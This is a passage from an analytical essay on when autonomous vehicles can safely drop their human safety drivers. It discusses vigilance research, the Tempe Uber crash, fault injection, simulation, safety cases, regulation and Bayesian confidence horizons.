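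| Average miles between failures | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without | Crashes the driver prevents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 200,000 | 70% | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 20% | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The combination performs worst in the second row, but the driver still prevents 18 crashes per million miles there. If supervision itself causes one crash per million miles, the driver is still useful in the first three rows but does more harm than good in the last two. The driver is dispensable in the last two rows mainly because the failure rate is low. At the second row's failure rate, a driver who caught only 2% of failures would also do slightly more harm than good, but removing that driver would leave 20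 crashes per million miles.

Templeton has the same worry in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, where he calls the middle of this range a possible "valley of danger". Ordinary cruise control needs a correction every few miles, which keeps drivers attentive, and an excellent system needs no driver. A system that is good but not excellent may lull even professional drivers into inattention. If this is right, a developer should tighten supervision as the car improves from poor to fairly good, even though relaxing it then seems most natural.

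### What experiments show about attention

Since the 1940s, when Mackworth tested radar operators, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch for rare signals. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews this work and its application to cars. People miss more signals as time passes. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the signals are rare, and both are true when a safety driver watches a good driving system.

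*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study involving professional air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. If a safety driver who catches 99% of failures got worse by the same proportion, they would catch only 84% and miss 16% instead of 1%.

McWilliams and Ward list 21 studies of people supervising partial automation, with between 10 and 184 participants and drives of up to an hour. All but two took place in simulators. In a common design, participants supervise until the automation switches off or fails to detect an object in the road, and the researchers time how long they take to brake or swerve. People generally respond more slowly the longer they have been supervising, and more slowly than people who have been driving manually. In the largest study, participants drove a simulator for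 35 minutes, either without automation or with the option of using it. They reported feeling less engaged after the drive than before it, and the drop was larger among those who used the automation.

Drowsiness adds to the problem. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* that supervising brings out sleepiness that manual driving conceals.

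These studies make it very likely that safety drivers become less attentive, but a developer can't use them to estimate by how much. Nine of the 21 used a single critical event per drive. Even one event in 35 minutes is more than 3,000 times as frequent as one in 2,000 hours, so the real decline could be much worse. On the other hand, safety drivers are trained and could lose their jobs, which might make the decline smaller. The review also excluded studies in which participants could do something else while supervising. This makes its results easier to interpret but leaves out a likely consequence of boredom. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people whose vigilance has declined tend to turn to other activities.

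Averages also hide differences between people, which *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) describes as large. If one safety driver misses 2% of failures and another misses 18%, the average is 10%, but the second driver accounts for nine in ten of the misses. Finding and replacing that driver would prevent more misses than improving everyone slightly.

Attention matters because takeovers leave little time. Many takeover experiments measure response time from an alarm, but a safety driver often has to notice the problem without one. The driver must see the hazard, realize that the car isn't going to respond to it, and then act. At 45 miles per hour, the car travels 66 feet each second. Waiting another second to see whether the car will brake by itself can use up most of the available time.

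### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with one safety driver. The investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
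| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

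The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to lessen the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

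The safety driver's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its drivers using their phones, although it rarely checked the videos from its in-car cameras. It fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's videos. In autumn 2017, Uber also went from two people per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's test unit had no safety division or formal safety plan.

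The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed the company's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Koopman (2018), a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on autonomous vehicle safety, had already warned against blaming the driver, since a lapse by a lone safety driver is to be expected. Streaming a show is a choice, unlike losing concentration after an hour of dull watching, and that matters for deciding who deserves blame. But either lapse makes supervision less effective, so a developer must count every failure its drivers miss.

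The crash doesn't fit neatly with the theory of rare failures. Drivers of Uber's cars reportedly had to intervene every 13 miles, and this driver had taken over after an alert from the system only 19 minutes before the crash. If those figures are typical, trouble was frequent enough that she should have expected more of it. Frequent takeovers don't guarantee an attentive driver. Perhaps most of them were so harmless that drivers learned nothing about danger, or perhaps drivers learned to wait for an alert.

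The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times in automated mode. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but the company could not tell from her personnel record whether she was watching the road.

### Keeping the driver effective

After the crash, Uber again put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes and help watch. If the second person catches only half of the failures that the first one misses, the crash rate of the later version in the example falls from one in 500,000 miles back to one in a million. The benefit is smaller if both relax at the same moments. But Templeton points out that a colleague makes the work less boring and can keep watch while the driver looks away for a few seconds.

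Uber also installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a system would very probably have gone off before the Tempe crash, since the driver looked down for three seconds or more seven times in the last three minutes. But it detects only where the driver is looking, so it protects better against phone use than against the mind-wandering that McWilliams and Ward describe, which can happen with both eyes on the road.

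Shift limits probably help less than expected. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two. This is sensible protection against fatigue, but the driver in the Tempe crash had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. If most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes, a break after two hours is too late to prevent it.

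Training has a similar limit. The driver in Tempe had completed a course of at least three weeks that included practice with motorized dummies standing in for jaywalkers. She had learned how to respond to a pedestrian in the road, but that training could help only if she saw one. Uber's drivers also learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but nobody regularly checked whether they did.

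The engineering standard for this work is SAE J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. It recommends pairing new safety drivers with experienced ones and telling drivers about every hardware or software update that affects how the car performs. Drivers need to know about updates because someone who has learned to trust one version may not be ready for a mistake that only the next version makes. The standard also advises against adjusting the software during a test unless a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

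Koopman writes in *Tesla's Autonomous Vehicle Testing Makes Everyone a Crash Test Dummy* that the standard incorporates the lessons of the Tempe crash, but that no company would pledge to conform to it. Tesla was then testing its software with about 10,000 customers, and companies may have changed their position since. Records of how often supervisors reviewed the videos and what they found would show more than a pledge. Uber had a rule against phones but could not document how often it had checked that drivers followed it.

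### The case against the driver

Safety drivers can cause crashes. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In most of them, another vehicle ran into the test vehicle. The test vehicle hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the safety driver steered away from an oncoming car that had entered the lane and hit a parked car. This might count as a crash caused by supervision, but only if the driving system would have avoided both cars. If the alternative was a head-on collision, the driver was right to steer away.

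A developer who relies on the driver may also leave out other protection. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in automated mode because Uber's radar could interfere with it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The factory system prevented the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain supported it. Uber's own system suppressed braking, partly to give the driver time to take over, without alerting her.

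This complicates the formula, which assumes that the failure rate is the same with and without a driver. A developer that had to test the car empty might have built better emergency braking, so the car would have failed less often. But the developer can make that improvement with the driver still in the car. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it both kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had two people in the car. Although false reassurance is a good reason to avoid designs that depend on a perfect driver, it is a weak reason to remove the driver.

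Cost is a stronger argument for removing the driver. If a safety driver costs a hypothetical $40 an hour, supervision at 25 miles per hour costs $1.60 a mile. That is $89,000 for each crash the driver prevents in the second row of the earlier table. In the last row, where the driver prevents one crash every 50 million miles, it is $80 million, and few people would pay that to prevent an ordinary collision. At a low enough failure rate, spending the money on safer crossings would save more people. But a developer who makes this argument admits that the driver still prevents some harm, and so has to show that the failure rate is low enough to accept.

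### What would show that the driver no longer helps

Supervised driving provides evidence about both sides of the condition fs > c. Each takeover that was needed prevents a failure and counts toward fs, while each crash that supervision causes counts toward c. Failures that the driver misses don't affect the comparison, since they would have caused a crash with or without the driver.

A developer needs about 3 million miles in which no takeover was needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the safety driver prevents less than one crash per million miles. Showing with the same confidence that supervision causes more than one crash per million miles would require at least seven such crashes over that distance. A developer whose safety drivers had caused seven crashes would do better to retrain them than to remove them. In practice, then, hardly anyone will be able to prove that safety drivers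 as such do more harm than good.

A driver who isn't watching can also produce a long record without needed takeovers, so the developer has to measure separately how well drivers supervise the car. Templeton suggests testing safety drivers on the road or in simulators to find out how often they miss an incident. On a closed course, the developer could make the car not react to a dummy in its path, without warning the driver and at most once in a long shift. If the drivers catch 30 out of 30 staged failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they miss is about 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 staged failures without a miss.

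The staged failures must resemble the real ones. Templeton expects the errors of car and driver to be roughly independent, and thinks drivers may even be more alert in the complex situations that cause the car trouble. But darkness can cause both to make more errors. If drivers catch 90% of failures by day and 50% at night, and four fifths of the car's failures happen at night, they catch only 58% overall. A test held entirely in daylight would measure 90%. Drivers on a closed course may also suspect a test and pay more attention, so the measured share of failures caught is probably too high.

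If a developer has a credible figure for the share of failures its safety drivers catch, it can estimate how the car would perform without them. If drivers who catch at least 90% of failures have no needed takeovers in 3 million miles, the car fails less than about once every 900,000 miles, at 95% confidence if the 90% figure is right. With the same drivers and the 10,000 miles driven by the vehicle in the example, the upper limit is about one failure every 3,000 miles. At that rate, the car would need its safety driver every few weeks.

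## What else must be shown before the safety driver is removed?

A safety driver does more than watch for driving errors. If the main computer shuts down, the driver stops the car. After a collision, the driver gets out to see whether anyone is hurt, and when firefighters need the street, the driver moves the car. Without a safety driver, the driving system and the company's remote staff have to handle these situations, and 1,000 uneventful drives give them almost no opportunity to do so.

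### What has to replace the person

A fault is a breakdown in the hardware or software, such as a dead sensor. It becomes a failure only if the car handles it badly enough to cause harm. The driving system has to detect the fault and then bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop in a place where it endangers nobody.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo's cars handle faults without a driver. The cars have backup actuators for braking and steering, because single ones fail too often for a car with no driver to take over. If the main computer fails, another can bring the car to a safe stop. After a total breakdown, lower-level computers apply the brakes wherever the car is. After a milder fault, the system drives on to a suitable place, such as a side street, and parks.

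Stopping isn't always safe. A car that halts in a freeway lane may cause a crash. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* lists the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco intersections during the power cut among the problems that preceded California's new rules. But after hitting someone, a car should usually stay where it is, instead of pulling over as the Cruise robotaxi did. A system that always stops at once, or always pulls over, will get one of these situations wrong.

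Remote staff can do only part of the safety driver's job. Waymo's remote staff can respond to queries from the system or tell a car to pull over, but they cannot steer it. In Austin in January 2026, a car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Webb and colleagues that the system needs no remote help with anything critical to safety.

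The 1,000 drives provide almost no evidence about how well the car's emergency functions work. If a serious fault occurs once every 50,000 miles on average, there is an 82% chance that none occurred in the 10,000 miles driven. If one had occurred, the safety driver would probably have taken over, and the drives would no longer have been free of interventions. So a run without interventions is probably one in which the emergency functions were never needed.

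Some of those functions may even have been broken. A car with a dead backup brake drives exactly as it would with a working one until the main brakes fail. Suppose the main brakes and the backup each fail once in a million miles, independently of each other. If the car tests the backup every 250 miles, the main brakes will fail while the backup is dead only about once in 8 billion miles. If the backup is tested only every 100,000 miles, this will happen about once in 20 million miles.

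### Causing faults on purpose

Developers can create faults instead of waiting for them. In fault injection, engineers unplug a camera, cut the power to the main computer or send false signals to the brakes, and see what the car does. They can do this on a track or on a test bench that connects real components to a simulated car. Waymo uses both methods to test how its braking and steering respond to faults.

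A few hundred fault-injection tests can show more about how the car handles faults than 10,000 miles on the road. If the car handles all of 300 injected faults correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share it mishandles is about 1%, by the rule of three. If a serious fault occurs once per 50,000 miles, that bound corresponds to at most one mishandled fault per 5 million miles.

But engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. If one in 20 real faults is of a kind they didn't list, and the car mishandles every such fault, these alone add one mishandled fault per million miles, five times the limit that the 300 tests seemed to establish. The timing of a fault also matters, because a computer shutdown is easier to handle on a straight track than halfway through a left turn.

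Redundant hardware has a similar limitation. A second computer helps when the first loses power, but not when both run the same software and neither recognizes the cones that close a lane.

### Simulation

Waymo was simulating millions of driverless miles a day by 2020, according to Webb and colleagues. Its engineers can replay recordings of old drives with new software in control and build scenarios from scratch that would be too dangerous to stage. However, most simulated miles of ordinary traffic are as uneventful as real ones.

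*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic. If the simulator produces such a cut-in every 10 miles, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Two crashes in 1,000 simulated miles then correspond to one crash per 500,000 real miles. The correction is mathematically sound, but the estimated crash rate is wrong if real cut-ins are more common than once every 10,000 miles, or if the simulated drivers don't brake and swerve as real ones do.

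The University of Michigan team tried the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware crashed about once every 330 simulated miles, by the team's estimate roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

A system that bad would have had about 30 crashes in the example's 10,000 miles, so road testing would also have exposed it. The experiment shows that the method can find a poor driving system. A developer whose road tests no longer find errors needs to know whether the system is good or excellent, which is much harder to determine by simulation.

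In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then head of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, says that simulation and component tests are best for finding rare problems and for covering situations too dangerous to stage. Road tests are better for finding problems that occur often or that arise only when all the parts work together. Neither kind of test reliably finds a danger that is both rare and unforeseen.

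Recordings from the 1,000 drives can be used to check the simulator. If the simulator predicts 40 cases of hard braking in 10,000 miles on the tested streets and the recordings contain 42, there is some reason to trust it. If they contain 80, the developer shouldn't use it to predict crashes. Waymo checks its simulator against real driving and uses track tests to make sure the simulated car brakes like the real one.

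### Staged conflicts and old crashes

On a closed course, engineers can move a dummy into the road or have another car cut in without endangering the public. The test uses the real sensors and brakes, so engineers don't have to assume that a simulator reproduces them correctly. But each test takes time. Liu and colleagues had limited resources and tested a Tesla in only two kinds of conflict, both of which it passed.

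They could test far more in simulation, where Autoware failed either six or eight of 14 scenarios (the paper gives both figures). They ran each case three times and counted a single collision as a failure. A system with a 10% chance of crashing in each run of a case would complete all three runs without a collision 73% of the time, so it takes many similar cases to show that a system can handle a scenario.

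The tester also has to decide what counts as good enough. Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. That is a higher standard than the average driver, but Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the model responds only once the conflict is visible. A good driver slows down beside a crowd of children before any of them runs into the road, and a system that doesn't slow down could still match the model.

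Developers can also reconstruct crashes that human drivers had and simulate what happens when the driving system replaces one of the drivers. In 2021 Waymo published such simulations for 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive, because a system that cannot be drunk and stops at red lights avoids many such crashes just by driving normally.

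Both results leave out errors that only a driving system makes, such as losing track of a pedestrian under the car, because records of human drivers' crashes don't contain them. Autonomous vehicles also crash in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

### How Waymo decides

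*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), lists the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a version is ready for driverless operation. Waymo still referred readers to these criteria in September 2026.

Six criteria compare the system's predicted driving with a target. They cover how well it avoids collisions that others start, how often it will crash, how often it will stop in bad places or need rescuing, whether it obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how it handles situations that could seriously injure someone. The other six mostly concern whether staff have done work such as analyzing hazards, closing security holes, resolving bugs and monitoring the cars after launch.

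None of the twelve criteria is a number of miles driven without an intervention. Supervised driving does supply data for several of them, including the predicted crash rate, which is based on both real and simulated collisions and near misses.

The specialists in charge of each method propose targets before the evaluation and report the results. A committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. Fixing the targets in advance stops the company from lowering them once it has seen the results. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, saying that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore know that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not how far below that benchmark the rate must be.

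Everyone in this chain also works for Waymo. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025) reports that outside auditors have reviewed the company's safety case and its remote assistance, and that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed its program for first responders. Such audits can show that a company follows a sensible procedure, but they are weaker evidence that its cars are safe, especially if the company chooses what the auditors examine.

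Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that data collected after launch confirm the company's predictions. This is a good check on the method for later releases, but it comes too late for the first one.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, starts from claims instead of test methods. In its published tree of claims, the top one is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. The five main claims below it are that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and withstand foreseeable misuse, and that the company is trustworthy. Readers can see from the tree what Aurora has to show, but to judge whether it has succeeded, they would need the evidence, most of which is not public.

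### A safety case for the vehicle in the example

Aurora's tree is the outline of a safety case. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists a goal, an argument and evidence as the three elements of a safety case. Railways and the military used safety cases long before developers of self-driving vehicles did.

UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories and the safety company Edge Case Research, is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases for such vehicles. It applies to any technology and does not prescribe a design process. The developer has to state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them, consider a long list of possible hazards and have an independent assessor check the result. After launch, it must keep checking whether its assumptions hold. UL 4600 does not require a specific crash rate or mileage.

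For the vehicle in the example, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe without a safety driver on certain city streets, at up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What could make the claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own errors cause no more crashes than the average car has | Simulation and the 1,000 drives | The simulator is inaccurate, or the safety driver missed errors |
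| It avoids collisions that others start as well as an attentive driver would | Staged conflicts and reconstructed crashes | People behave in ways that nobody staged |
| It detects its own faults and stops safely | Fault injection and regular tests of the backups | A fault occurs that was not on the list |
| After a crash, it stays put until everyone is accounted for | Track tests with dummies | The impact damages the sensors it needs |
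| It stays out of conditions it cannot handle | Track tests with water, cones and closed lanes | Nobody recognized a condition as dangerous |
| The company can help or stop its vehicles at any time | Drills with many simultaneous requests | The phone network is down |

The 1,000 drives appear only in the first row, and even there they can at best rule out crash rates more than about 90 times the average car's. The evidence that the vehicle crashes no more often than the average car has to come from the simulation, so a reviewer should spend more time on the simulator than on the drives.

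Strong evidence in the other rows can't make up for weak evidence in the first, because good brakes don't help a car that fails to see a pedestrian. Evidence in the other rows can still justify more prior confidence that the vehicle is safe, which reduces the miles it has to drive.

A safety case also has a weakness that a mileage requirement lacks, because the developer who writes it wants to launch and can nearly always find an argument for doing so. The last column is therefore the most useful one for an independent reviewer, who should try to show that each thing it lists has happened.

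### What the law requires

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. Besides completing the required test miles, applicants must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the earlier rules, as SFCTA describes them, companies themselves certified that their vehicles could operate safely.

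Even if a vehicle completes the 50,000 miles with a safety driver and has no failures, that rules out only failure rates above one in 16,700 miles, so here too most of the evidence that the vehicle is safe has to come from the safety case.

A company needs separate permits from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules leave those requirements unchanged. SFCTA found that, as of September 2025, the commission had set broad safety goals but no minimum performance standards.

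Some of California's new rules deal with the safety driver's other jobs. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that companies must answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and direct their vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of an order. The rules also set training standards for remote staff. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a further rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

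In August 2026, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to repeal the part of the rules that allows heavy trucks. Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, received the first test permits days later, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

A developer who finds California's rules too strict can go to another state. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* lists at least 26 states with less prescriptive rules.

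US federal law does not require a company to complete a set number of test miles or present a safety argument before it removes the safety driver. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, but as of September 2025, according to SFCTA, NHTSA had set no minimum safety standard for the driving system. The agency collects crash reports and can press for a recall when it finds a defect. Koopman points out that recalls address specific defects. A car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason can therefore stay on the road.

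Britain asks for an argument that a self-driving vehicle is safe. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed approving vehicles either under international standards or through separate assurance that they are at least as safe (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

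This standard is stricter than matching average human driving, since the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records the miles of careful and competent drivers separately. A developer will probably have to compare its system with a model of such a driver, as Waymo does. The government planned to permit pilot services from spring 2026 and to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

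A draft UN regulation on automated driving would also require an argument, in the form of a safety case, along with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports of incidents after launch. Many countries use type approval, under which an authority checks a vehicle model before anyone may sell it, and a UN forum in Geneva writes the shared technical rules. One of the forum's working parties approved the draft in January 2026, for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations usually come into force about half a year after adoption, so developers would not yet have had to comply in December 2026.

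| Authority | Fixed mileage | Safety argument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without | Yes | Adopted in April 2026; the truck rules face a lawsuit |
| US federal government | No | No | No minimum standard for driving systems as of September 2025 |
| Britain | No | Yes | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| United Nations | No | Yes | Draft approved in January 2026 |

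### Is a low average enough?

Koopman and Widen consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for a developer to show that its cars would cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. They also want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, prevent driving that would be negligent in a human, follow the industry's own safety standards, satisfy regulators about particular defects and address questions of fairness.

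Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who never chose to get into the vehicle, are worse off. An average can also credit the driving system with a benefit that comes from something else. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, entirely because each of its vehicles has automatic emergency braking. The driving system could make these vehicles more dangerous than they would be with a person driving, and a comparison with older cars that lack this braking would not show it.

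Koopman requires a vehicle to meet every criterion, so a low death rate doesn't excuse running red lights. Waymo also uses several criteria, but its board weighs them together. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although a single event has blocked one in the past. Koopman's rule is harder to relax under pressure to launch. But the more criteria there are, the more likely a vehicle that would save lives is to fail one of them. He tries to avoid this by asking only for reasonably good performance on each.

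His approach can be used before launch, when nobody can measure a death rate. For example, a developer can test on a track whether the car stops for a school bus.

One objection to demands like these is that delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths. The R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake*, an essay based on test data from 2017, says that proving on private tracks that driverless cars are safer could take decades, while nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The think tank adds that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because every crash makes headlines and a serious one could put them out of business.

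As evidence, the essay mentions that Waymo's driverless cars near Phoenix had had no reported accidents. But Waymo had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver by September 2020, according to Webb and colleagues, and fewer when the essay appeared. Even 74,000 miles without a crash would not rule out a crash rate 12 times the average car's.

The pressures on companies are real, as Cruise found when it lost its driverless permits, but they mostly take effect after somebody has been hurt. Companies also respond to them differently. Uber faced the same pressures before the Tempe crash, yet its test unit had no safety division.

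The number of deaths a delay could cause depends on what is being delayed. The fleet of 100 cars from the earlier examples covers 3.65 million miles a year. At the national rate for human drivers, that many miles would result in about 0.04 deaths. Keeping safety drivers in those cars for another year would therefore cause almost no additional deaths, even if the driving system would never have killed anyone.

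The harm from delay becomes large if every later stage also slips by a year. If driverless cars eventually do a tenth of American driving at half the human death rate, they will save about 2,000 lives a year, so reaching that point a year later would mean about 2,000 more deaths. However, a bad crash can also cause such a delay. Uber stopped testing for nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise no longer operates. Concern about delay is therefore also a reason to test how vehicles handle faults and staged conflicts before the first launch, since these tests take far less time than recovering from a crash they could have prevented.

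## Can the safety driver be withdrawn in stages?

A developer can withdraw its safety drivers in stages. It can start with ten empty cars on quiet streets, in daylight and dry weather, and add cars, darkness and faster roads as long as nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, the developer can go back a stage. Each stage has to supply some of the evidence for the next.

Brad Templeton defends a plan like this in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*. He thinks developers should aim for "progressively demonstrating lower risk" instead of proving a fixed level of safety, because they will replace their software long before they have driven enough miles for a proof. In his plan, track tests, simulation and supervised drives only have to justify a trial without safety drivers, during which the developer monitors incidents closely. After an early incident, the developer must either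 show that it was bad luck or go back to using the track or safety drivers. It can also keep its cars off the kind of road that caused the trouble, which strands fewer customers than stopping the whole fleet.

Suppose the ten cars together drive 1,000 miles a day, and the developer ends the trial if a police-reported crash occurs in the first 30 days. Cars that crash ten times as often as the average car have a 63% chance of failing this trial, while average cars have a 9% chance. The trial therefore separates bad cars from average ones fairly well, though Templeton is a little too optimistic when he says that a developer would never have to pull a car that meets the safety goal. The trial is almost useless for detecting a high death rate, because cars with ten times the human rate would kill someone about once in 8.4 million miles, and ten cars would need 23 years to drive that far.

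### How far does a clean record reach?

Templeton does not say how much more driving a clean stage justifies. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate it. They ask how much longer a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. A mishap is whatever harmful event the developer wants to avoid, provided that the driving system causes it. They call the answer the confidence horizon, and it comes from a form of conservative Bayesian inference:

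1. The developer states a prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so would never cause a mishap. Say this is 92%.
2. With the remaining 8% probability, the system does have such a fault and will cause a mishap sooner or later. The developer makes no claim about how soon.
3. The system operates for some time without a mishap.
4. The method looks for the failure rate that, if the system has a fault, makes the future look worst. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely would probably get through the next period too, so the worst rate lies in between.
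5. The horizon is the longest future period for which the chance of no mishap is still 95% in this worst case.

Write P for the prior probability, x for the chance that a faulty system gets through the past period, and k for the length of the future period as a multiple of the past one. After a past period without a mishap, the chance of none in the future period is

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

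With P = 0.92 and k = 5, this reaches its minimum of 95.2% when x is about 0.69. The horizon is therefore about five times as long as the past period. In this worst case, a faulty system's average time between failures is 2.7 times the past period, so it is likely to pass the test but unlikely to get through the horizon without failing.

For the vehicle with 1,000 clean drives, the horizon is 5,000 more drives. At ten drives a day per vehicle, one vehicle would take 500 days to complete them, but a fleet of 100 would take five. If the fleet has no mishap in that time, the record grows to 6,000 drives and the next horizon is 30,000, which the fleet would complete in 30 days. The horizon after that would take the fleet 180 days.

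This looks like a lot of confidence from 1,000 drives, but nearly all of it comes from the 92%. Each stage may carry a risk of up to 5%, yet all the stages together can't carry more than 8%, because the developer assumed from the start that the system would probably never fail. With other priors, the same 1,000 drives give these horizons at 95% confidence:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Further drives | Time for a fleet of 100 |
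|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 92% | 5 | 5,000 | 5 days |
| 90% | 3 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 82% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 day |
| 50% | 0.2 | 200 | 5 hours |
| 7% | 0.04 | 40 | 1 hour |

Raising the prior from 90% to 93% more than triples the horizon, but few developers could explain why they are 93% confident rather than 90%. With a prior of 50%, the fleet would have to stop on its first day.

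The horizon also applies only to the kinds of mishap that could have shown up in the past period, so clean supervised drives justify almost no confidence in the car's emergency functions.

### Growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet gets through it faster. Suppose a company starts from nothing and adds the same number of cars every month. Its total driving then grows with the square of the time since it started. To use up a horizon of k times its past driving, the company has to multiply its total by k + 1, which takes √(k + 1) times as long as it has been operating so far. After a time t, the horizon therefore lasts for another

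(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, this is 1.45t. A year without a mishap gives 95% confidence for almost another year and a half, whether the company adds two cars a month or 200.

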